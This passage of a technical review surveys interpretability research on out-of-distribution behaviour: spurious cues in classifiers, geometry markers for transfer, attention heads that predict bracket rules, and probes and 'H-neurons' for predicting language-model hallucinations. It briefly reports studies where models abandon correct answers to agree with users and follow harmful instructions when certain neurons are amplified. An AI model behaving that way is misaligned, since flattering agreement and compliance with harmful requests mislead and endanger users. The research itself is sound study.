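| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

After the repair, the network missed far fewer malignant lesions but raised more false alarms on benign lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. For both diagnoses, accuracy was still more than 10 points higher when a patch was present. This may be because the new layer learned to tell real patches from the ones the researchers had to paste into the malignant images.

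Le and colleagues also inspected the neurons. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of its connections, including those from neurons that responded mainly to patches. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. Setting such a neuron to zero would remove useful information about the lesion along with the cue, and keeping it leaves the network open to the same error. Retraining the last layer can't separate the lesion from the patch, because the neuron's activation already combines them.

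Finally, worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. A network repaired to ignore backgrounds could still rely on image blur, which its Waterbirds score would not measure.

### Cues that nobody knows to look for

The repair experiments on birds, faces and skin lesions used cues the researchers already knew. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which a user has to discover the cue. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to a single class of training images. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They kept only networks that clearly relied on the cue, meaning that adding it to images of other classes changed the network's answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

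They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution highlights the pixels that influenced an answer. They tried four versions of it.
- Concept activation, in the form of a method called TCAV, measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

Attribution and TCAV could confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes when the user knew the cue, but they worked less well for blur. No method reliably distinguished the faulty networks from normal ones when the user didn't know the cue and had only images without it. Attribution also raised false alarms by highlighting cues that a normal network did not use.

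Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible cues, none of the three kinds of explanation helped them detect the problem. With a warning, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 response, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

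Adebayo and colleagues did not test neuron inspection, so their result doesn't directly apply to it. TCAV is the closest of their methods, since it also uses internal activations, but it only tests concepts that the user has already thought of. A neuron's top images can reveal others. If a hospital tag is common in the training data and a neuron responds to it, the tag will appear in those images whether or not anyone suspected it. The crowd workers in Salient ImageNet identified many cues without receiving a list of them.

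However, those workers had to decide whether a feature belonged to the object, which is a strong hint. Nobody had planted the cues either, so the study can't show how many the workers missed. Singla and Feizi acknowledged that their method may fail for cues that heatmaps can't localise, and a blurred background could also be hard to recognise from five images. To measure how often people find a cue by inspection, researchers could plant one and show people only the neurons' top images, without warning them.

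## Forecasting a model's behaviour from its activity on familiar data

A developer who finds a misleading cue in a network still doesn't know how well the network will perform on new data. Some researchers try to forecast this before any new data arrive. They calculate a number, called a marker, from the network and its activity on ID data, and test whether it predicts how the whole network behaves on OOD data. Liu and colleagues made one such forecast when they ranked models by neuron coverage. This task differs from OOD detection, which judges one input at a time. It also differs from predicting whether single answers are wrong, which *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) does using internal causal features.

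Markers should be compared against a simple baseline, the model's accuracy on familiar data (ID accuracy). For many shifts, plotting different models' ID accuracy against their accuracy on the new data (OOD accuracy) gives points close to a straight line, a pattern that *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes as "accuracy on the line". If the line is OOD accuracy = 1.2 × ID accuracy − 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy should reach 78% on the new data. Finding the line requires testing other models on the new data first. A marker requires no such test, but it is useful only if it distinguishes between models that ID accuracy does not.

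### The shape of a class's activations

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for markers in the penultimate layer of image classifiers. Each image gives one activation per neuron in that layer, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The images of one class form a cloud of points.

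The simplest measure of a cloud's shape is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the cloud spreads out in:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λs are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. Four variances of 1 give 16/4 = 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 144/84 ≈ 1.7, because most of the spread is in one direction.

This ratio ignores the other classes. Chou and colleagues also used measures that depend on how well a flat boundary can separate the classes. Suppose someone replaces a layer's neurons with a smaller number of random combinations of them. The critical dimension N is the smallest number of combinations at which a flat boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. For P classes,

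N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

D, R and Ψ are the effective dimension, radius and utility. To calculate them, the method draws many random directions t and finds, for each one, the point in each class's cloud that matters most for separating the classes. This point is the sum of a class centre c and a deviation v from it. When the clouds are spheres with unrelated positions and directions, the measures have simple forms:

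- The effective dimension D is the average of (v·t)²/|v|². It is the number of directions in which a class varies, counting only variation that matters for separating the classes.
- The effective radius R is the square root of the average of |v|²/|c|², so it compares the spread of a class with the distance of its centre from zero.
- The effective utility Ψ is the average of ((v·t)/((c + v)·t))². It lies between 0 and 1, and it approaches 0 when each class collapses to a point.

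With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the critical dimension is 20/(0.9 × 2) = 11.1. Lowering the effective dimension D to 8 reduces the critical dimension to 8.9, so the known classes become easier to separate.

The same compression can hurt performance on new classes. A network that separates cats from trucks could keep only a single direction, for fur. It could not then tell a rabbit from a fox. A network that had also kept ear length would have a higher effective dimension and could separate them. Chou and colleagues call the loss of such information overspecialization, and expected low dimension and low utility to be warning signs.

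### Correlations with performance on new classes

The researchers trained convolutional networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), they combined four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

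For the OOD test, they froze each network, removed its last layer and trained a linear probe (a new linear classifier) on the penultimate activations for CIFAR-100 or shrunken ImageNet images. They used the probe's accuracy on held-out images as the OOD performance. This measures how well the network's features transfer to new classes. It does not measure the error rate of the original classifier, which would be wrong on every image from a new class.

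The table gives the range of correlations with probe accuracy that Chou and colleagues reported in their conference poster, across 16 combinations of architecture, optimizer and OOD dataset. They calculated every marker from CIFAR-10 test images.

| Marker | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |
| Share of activations that are not zero | 0.00 | 0.85 |
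| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Effective dimension correlated positively with transfer in all 16 combinations, while test accuracy correlated positively in seven and negatively in nine. A developer without OOD data therefore could not know whether to prefer the more accurate network or the less accurate one, even when accuracy was strongly correlated with transfer. In one set of VGG networks, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with transfer, slightly stronger than effective dimension's 0.94.

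Each of these correlations is across networks of a single architecture, so they don't show that the marker can rank a ResNet against a VGG. The marker also fails for untrained networks, whose effective dimension is very high even though their features are poor. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend it only for networks with similar ID accuracy.

The original classifiers were tested on one kind of shift, CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as noise, fog and low contrast. No probe is needed because the classes stay the same. In this test, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though not perfectly reliable, and the link between compression and failure disappeared. This result is more relevant to a hospital that replaces its scanner but keeps the same diagnostic classes.

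### Choosing between published models

Chou and colleagues then applied the two markers to 20 ImageNet architectures, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set with higher ImageNet accuracy. They chose the version with higher effective dimension and utility, but made no choice if the two markers disagreed or the gap was within the measurement error. They checked their choices by training probes on nine other datasets, including ones of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

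The differences were large for one small RegNet, a convolutional network. Its newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. Probe accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.2% on flowers and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft.

The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), which Chou and colleagues contrast with 37% for choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy. This contrast overstates the markers' advantage. The two percentages apparently cover different sets of architectures, since the 126 comparisons cover 14, while 37.22% matches 67 of 180, which would be all 20. More seriously, the older weights usually transferred better, so always choosing them, without measuring any activations, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The markers' whole advantage over always choosing the older weights comes from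 one architecture, a wide ResNet, for which they correctly pointed to the newer weights.

Other markers did about as well, with 62% to 76% of verdicts correct, so the evidence supports geometric measures in general more than effective dimension in particular. The choice of weights also mattered less when the researchers retrained all of a network's layers on flowers or cars. The older weights sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions reached a similar accuracy by the end.

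### Two rules for brackets

Networks can also differ in which rule they follow on unfamiliar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied this with a task simple enough for them to write down the possible rules. They trained 270 small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

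- The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. For example, (()) is true under both and)) is false under both. The OOD strings satisfied only the counting rule, as)( does:

| Position | Symbol | Opened so far | Closed so far | More closed than opened? |
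|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | No |

The totals are equal, so the counting rule labels the string true. The third position violates the nesting rule, which labels it false.

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they behaved very differently on OOD strings. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every OOD string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Eighteen single-layer models apparently used neither rule and answered according to whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those labelled false.

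### Forecasting the rule from attention

A Transformer's attention heads determine how much information each position takes from earlier positions. The researchers looked at how each head distributed its attention when the model read the marker at the end of a string, where it gives its answer. A head "tracks violations" on a string if its attention to every violating position is higher than its attention to any other position, or if it is lower in every case. On a string with the brackets above, attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 would qualify, as would a pattern with the lowest attention on the third position. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violating and non-violating positions.

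Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on OOD strings. The table gives the AUROC for ranking models that follow the nesting rule above the others. The attention statistics are general measures, such as the largest attention weight, and a classifier combined them without any information about the nesting rule. The training settings are the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay.

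| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with a new depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For a model trained like others whose OOD behaviour is known, the training settings give the best forecast, so there is no need to examine the model's internals. Attention was useful for new combinations of settings, where forecasts from the settings alone were close to chance. The last column is also a fairer test of the heads. One-layer models never had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule, so part of the 0.85 comes from telling shallow models from deep ones.

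The researchers found a similar link in 79 larger Transformers that turned English statements into questions. The familiar sentences fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb". For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Attention heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would use the second rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

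### A head can predict a rule and suppress it

It would be natural to assume that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, the researchers ablated the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. The result depended on the type of head:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, so the heads seem to support it.
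- Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so the heads had been suppressing the rule that they predict.

Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. However, the researchers had sorted the heads for this comparison by their behaviour on OOD strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on OOD strings. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecast must, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The suppressing heads are therefore not exactly the ones the forecast relies on. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

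A forecast can still work in such cases, as a barometer can forecast rain without causing it. But the fact that a head predicts a model's behaviour does not justify removing or strengthening that head to repair the model. Testing the ablation on familiar data does not reliably show its effect on unfamiliar data either. In the bracket models, the ablation lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24.

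All of this evidence concerns attention, meaning where a head takes its information from. It doesn't show that single-neuron activations would predict the rule equally well.

### Changes in what a decision relies on

Two studies from May 2026 tried to improve on plain activations by taking account of how the network uses them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, calculated each neuron's contribution to the score of an image's correct class. The contribution is the neuron's average activation over the image, multiplied by the gradient, which is how strongly the score responds to that neuron. The list of contributions is the image's decision pattern, and its shift is

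shift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the image's pattern and the class's average training pattern.

If the average pattern for dogs is (3, 1, 0) and a new dog has the pattern (1, 1, 2), the cosine is 4/(√10 × √6) = 0.52 and the shift is 0.48. A dog with the pattern (6, 2, 0) has a shift of 0, because only the proportions matter.

Across three image datasets and several convolutional networks, decision pattern shift had a correlation of at least 0.78 with an image's generalization gap, which is its loss minus the average training loss for its class. Part of this correlation is built in, because the contributions add up to roughly the score of the correct class, and the loss falls as that score rises. Calculating the shift also requires the test image and its correct label, which are enough to check directly whether the network was wrong. The shift can therefore help describe a failure,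 but it can't forecast one from familiar data.

It describes some shifts better than others. When CIFAR-10 images were corrupted enough to lower accuracy by about 25%, 50% and 70%, the patterns moved steadily further from the training average. On STL-10, a set of similar photographs from another source, they stayed close to the in-distribution results although the network lost some accuracy. A version that used plain activations correlated about as well with the gap overall, but it also gave high values to many images that the network classified correctly, so it was partly measuring harmless change.

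### Paths instead of activations

In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) compare classes by the connections they use between neurons. Like MAGDiff, their method multiplies each neuron's activation by the weight of its connection to a neuron in the next layer. It marks the connection as significant if the product exceeds a threshold based on the sum of all products entering the same neuron. For each class, it records how often every connection is significant, then compares two classes by the divergence between these frequencies. If a connection is significant for 90% of penguins and 50% of cheeseburgers, its divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

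They reasoned that a robust network should send different classes along different paths. To check this, they compared normally trained networks with untrained ones and with a network that had memorized random labels, and so had learned nothing general. The table shows the average separation between classes. The activation measure is energy distance, which compares two clouds of points.

| Network | Paths, ImageNet | Paths, ImageNet-R | Activations, ImageNet |
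|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, untrained | 0.008 | 0.026 | 13.6 |
| InceptionV3, random labels | 0.012 | 0.006 | 29.6 |
| InceptionV3, trained | 0.365 | 0.064 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.009 | 0.003 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.227 | 0.078 | 13.7 |
| ViT-B/32, untrained | 0 | 0 | 30.9 |
| ViT-B/32, trained | 0.121 | 0.034 | 24.3 |

The path measure clearly separates the normally trained networks from the rest on ImageNet, and it falls by a factor of three to six on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Among the three InceptionV3 networks, the activation measure is highest for the memorizing one, and training lowers the measure for the other two architectures.

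The advantage of paths over activations depends on the threshold and the frequencies, not only on including the weights. Khaitan and Banerjee also tried averaging the products of weights and activations directly, without marking them as significant or not, and this version also failed.

The check is also easy, because accuracy on any held-out images would be enough to identify a network that has memorized random labels. Khaitan and Banerjee did not report whether networks with better-separated paths lose less accuracy under a shift, and three ImageNet architectures would be too few to establish this. Measuring the fall on ImageNet-R requires labelled OOD images, so only the ImageNet column could be used as a forecast.

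*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) makes a stronger case against relying on activations. It reports a proof that measures based only on activation geometry can fail to distinguish networks with robust circuits, the parts that carry out a computation, from networks whose circuits aren't robust. This doesn't contradict Chou and colleagues' correlations, because a marker that isn't guaranteed to work can still work among networks that differ only in their training settings. It may fail on other kinds of network.

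### Larger models and unknown shifts

This seems to have happened with vision transformers. In Chou and colleagues' comparison of published weights, the markers were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks (81%) but in only 12 of 27 for the three vision transformers (44%). For the largest, ViT-H/14, the markers ranked the older weights higher and were right on one dataset out of nine. Three models are a small sample, and the differences between their two sets of weights are not the same as for the convolutional networks. Still, the rule came from small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it did worst on vision transformers, which resemble those networks least.

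The bracket experiment is limited in a different way, because the researchers knew both rules in advance and defined a hierarchical head by the condition on which the rules differ. The general attention statistics don't require this knowledge, but combining them into a forecast requires a collection of similar models whose OOD behaviour someone has already measured. The researchers could train 270 bracket models because each had at most about 150,000 parameters. Training that many large language models is impractical, and the researchers expect single heads to matter less in models of that size.

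Developers may also need a forecast less than these studies suggest. Anyone transferring a network to images of flowers or skin lesions needs labelled examples to train the new classifier, and can hold some back to compare the candidate networks directly. A marker is more useful when the future task is unknown, but then nobody can check whether its usual correlation holds.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a less demanding use. Developers would analyse a model on familiar data to identify inputs that might cause trouble, then test those inputs before release. If they found a head that tracks violations, for example, they would have reason to try strings such as `)(`, and the model's answers would show which rule it follows.

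## Predicting individual errors from internal activations

Knowing which rule a model follows on unfamiliar data is not enough to identify its wrong answers. Output confidence gives each answer a score, and several groups have tried to improve on it by training a predictor on the model's activations. Most study language models, which can produce false answers, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones.

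### Training a correctness probe

A correctness probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether its answer is right. To build one, a developer asks the model many questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and records the activations at one point in the model. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, where a token is a word or part of a word. The developer then fits weights w and a constant b so that

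p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Here h is the list of activations. With two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the activations (1.5, 1) give p = σ(2) = 0.88, and (0.5, 2) give p = σ(−1) = 0.27.

A probe can learn to use any difference between right and wrong answers in its training data, even one that has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose a model's short answers to quiz questions are usually right and its long answers are usually wrong. A probe can score well by detecting the answer's length. The same probe would fail on questions whose right answers are long, and testing it on more quiz questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

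In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a cue like this in RAGTruth, a popular test set that covers answering questions, writing summaries and turning structured data into text. For one Llama-2 model, 86% of the data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for an established probe and 0.746 for the best version of a more elaborate detector.

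Dubanowska and colleagues trained linear probes to detect hallucinations from a model's activations. RAGTruth's data-to-text prompts use JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe could identify them perfectly from the activations. The hallucination probes scored 0.795 on the whole RAGTruth collection but only 0.64 to 0.69 on individual tasks, where the JSON cue doesn't help. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, a probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.514, close to chance.

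A misleading cue can also come from the language model's own training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that confidence-based detectors and activation-based detectors both got worse as the spurious correlation in that data became stronger. Detectors that use activations instead of confidence can therefore still miss errors that the model has learned to make consistently.

### Finding the activity that a task depends on

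Jing Huang, Junyi Tao and colleagues tried to avoid such cues in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by using only activity that the model needs to do the task. They tested this approach mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

In one task, the model has to identify the name that appears only once. For example, given the prompt "Alice and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to", the right answer is "Alice". Earlier research suggested that the model solves this by computing the answer's position, which is "first" here because Alice is named before Ben. Position is a causal variable, an intermediate value that determines the answer.

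To find the activity that represents the position, the researchers swap activity between two prompts:

1. The base prompt is the one about Alice and Ben. Its answer is in first position.
2. The source prompt is "Carla and David were working at the shop. Carla decided to give a pen to". Its answer, David, is in second position.
3. The researchers run the model on the base prompt but overwrite part of its activity with the corresponding activity from the source prompt.
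4. If that part represents the position and nothing else, the model now answers "Ben", the second name in the base prompt. The answer "Alice" would suggest that the swapped activity doesn't affect the choice, and "David" would suggest that it carries the name itself.

The position may be spread over many neurons, so the method searches for a set of directions in the activations instead of single neurons. It replaces only the component along those directions:

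new activations = base − P(base) + P(source),

where P keeps the component along the chosen directions. If the base activations are (3, 5), the source activations are (−2, 1) and the only direction is the first neuron, the new activations are (−2, 5). The method adjusts the directions until swaps between training prompts produce the expected answers as often as possible. For the name task, Huang and colleagues used 256 directions, in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name. They trained the method on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly.

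### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model has computed the causal variable in its usual way. Suppose the correct answer to a new prompt is the first name in it. The researchers copy the activity that encodes the answer's position from this run into runs on other prompts that the model had answered correctly. Each of those runs should now produce the first name in its own prompt. If 19 out of 20 do, the score is 0.95 and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right, whereas a score of 0.55 would make the answer more doubtful. A variant uses the probability of the expected words instead of counting successes.

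Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't require these extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict the position from the same activity, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely position. A probability of 0.97 for "first" suggests that the model's answer is right, while 0.55 suggests that the activity doesn't clearly indicate either position.

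Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which are rare when a model is accurate. But both can miss errors. Value probing gives a high score whenever the position is clear, even if it is wrong. Counterfactual simulation has the same weakness if researchers infer the expected position from the model's answer instead of the prompt, as Huang and colleagues allow.

### Results under ten shifts

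Huang and colleagues tested the model on five tasks, each under two shifts that changed the prompts but not the task. Besides identifying names, the model had to judge whether a price fell within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers under seven of the shifts. For confidence, it gives the best of four versions, which differ in the tokens they use and in temperature.

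| Shift | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices: another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
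| Exam questions: distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Its largest lead in the table came when the researchers replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets. This lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%, but counterfactual simulation still separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly.

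The two probes differ only in where they read the network's activity, so the difference in their scores comes from that choice. On the poets' names, the probe on the causal variable scored 0.806 and the probe on the last token scored 0.607. The last-token probe had scored 0.822 on familiar prompts, but it fell to 0.444, worse than chance, when the researchers reworded the name task as a story followed by a question.

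Value probing was much less reliable. It scored only 0.611 on the poets' names, perhaps because a linear classifier can assign high confidence to activations far from those it was trained on. Using a causal variable is therefore not enough to predict errors reliably, and most of the advantage in the name task came from testing what the activations do in other runs.

### When confidence does as well

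Confidence was better than counterfactual simulation on longer Harry Potter passages (0.931 against 0.860) and on familiar exam questions (0.810 against 0.785). In the city task, the two were almost equally good under a mild shift, where the prompt's worked examples used cities in Vietnam. The model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence scored 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932. With cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence's score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

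The best version of confidence also differs between test sets. The version that scored 0.931 on longer Harry Potter passages used only the answer tokens, and it scored 0.491 on reworded prompts. The best version for the reworded prompts used the first few tokens of the response, and it scored 0.626 on the longer passages. A developer without labelled OOD data wouldn't know which to use, so the table overstates how well confidence would work in practice.

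The main drawback of counterfactual simulation is that it requires knowing in advance how the model performs the task. Huang and colleagues took their causal variables from earlier research. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only step they are known to share is choosing the position of an option. Knowing this step still helped, but the gain was smaller than in the name task. Huang and colleagues suggest that automated methods could find more causal variables, but didn't test this.

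The method works best on tasks such as finding the unrepeated name or comparing two prices, where it is least needed because a short program could check the model's answer without looking at its activations. Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation, since each answer requires several extra runs. For that reason, the researchers didn't run it on their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

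### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons that predict errors, without relying on knowledge of how the model performs a task. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly. This removed questions the model sometimes got right by luck.

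They then calculated how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer itself:

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the layer's total output vector.

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.4, it adds the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the total output has length 20, the neuron's contribution is 0.05. A linear classifier, trained with a penalty that forced most of its weights to zero, used these contributions to predict hallucinations. The neurons it gave positive weights, called "H-neurons", made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons.

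The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, across six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would give 50%. The comparison classifiers used the same number of neurons, chosen at random.

| Test questions | H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 70.1–83.6 | 56.1–68.4 |
| General questions from another source | 63.3–71.5 | 53.0–59.7 |
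| Biomedical questions | 66.0–75.5 | 52.8–66.9 |
| Questions about invented things | 43.1–96.7 | 50.6–80.9 |

The classifiers kept some of their accuracy on biomedical questions, although they were trained only on trivia. Results on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, were much less consistent. Accuracy was above 95% for two models but only 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, below both chance and the random-neuron baseline. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons only with random neurons, so their results don't show whether H-neurons predict errors better than output confidence.

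They also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result.

### Attempts to replicate the result

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the search in five models and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. Those trained on general knowledge scored between 0.510 and 0.634 on the other domains. Transfer between law and science was a partial exception, with scores of about 0.7 in both directions.

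Some classifiers tended to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons may indicate errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that the classifier detected which answer the model gave. If most errors on code were "yes" and most errors on moral questions were "no", a classifier that detected "yes" would reverse its ranking. Some tests also had as few as 26 examples.

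*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer. In a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on general questions from another source. All three sets consist of questions with short factual answers, whereas the six domains in the other study also differ in the kind of task. Together, the results suggest that the classifiers transfer between similar question sets but not to very different tasks.

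The choice of neurons was less stable than the predictions. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues found in the Gemma model, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had not selected. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, and a small change in the training data can reverse the choice. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. The signal may be real, but many different lists of H-neurons would work about equally well.

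The evidence that H-neurons cause factual errors is weak. When Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero, the hallucination rate changed by only 0.19 percentage points. Cavus and colleagues found a statistically significant effect, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect if these neurons caused hallucinations. Suppressing them lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Like the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule, H-neurons can be useful for prediction without being a good target for repair.

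### Probes for truth

Other researchers train probes to tell true statements from false ones. This task differs from predicting errors because the model reads the statement instead of producing it, but a general signal of truth could also reveal when a model's own answer is false.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belonged together, and "not" reverses what that implies about truth. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well, but a test on statements without negation would not have shown this advantage.

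In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 when the model abandoned its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of examples together, including these cases of false agreement, did well on every kind. The model's activations therefore contained a general signal, but the researchers needed examples of the unusual failure to find it. Lee and Kang's detectors for unfamiliar images had a similar limitation.

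### Removing cues from the labels

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues tried to remove misleading cues by changing what the probe learns to predict (*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, 2026). They added "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict the label by itself.

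They trained these balanced probes on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things. The table compares the balanced probes' AUROC with that of ordinary correctness probes.

| Model | TriviaQA, ordinary | TriviaQA, balanced | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
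|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.615 | 0.732 | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes were better on TriviaQA and worse on the other two datasets, as we would expect if the probes relied on cues specific to TriviaQA.

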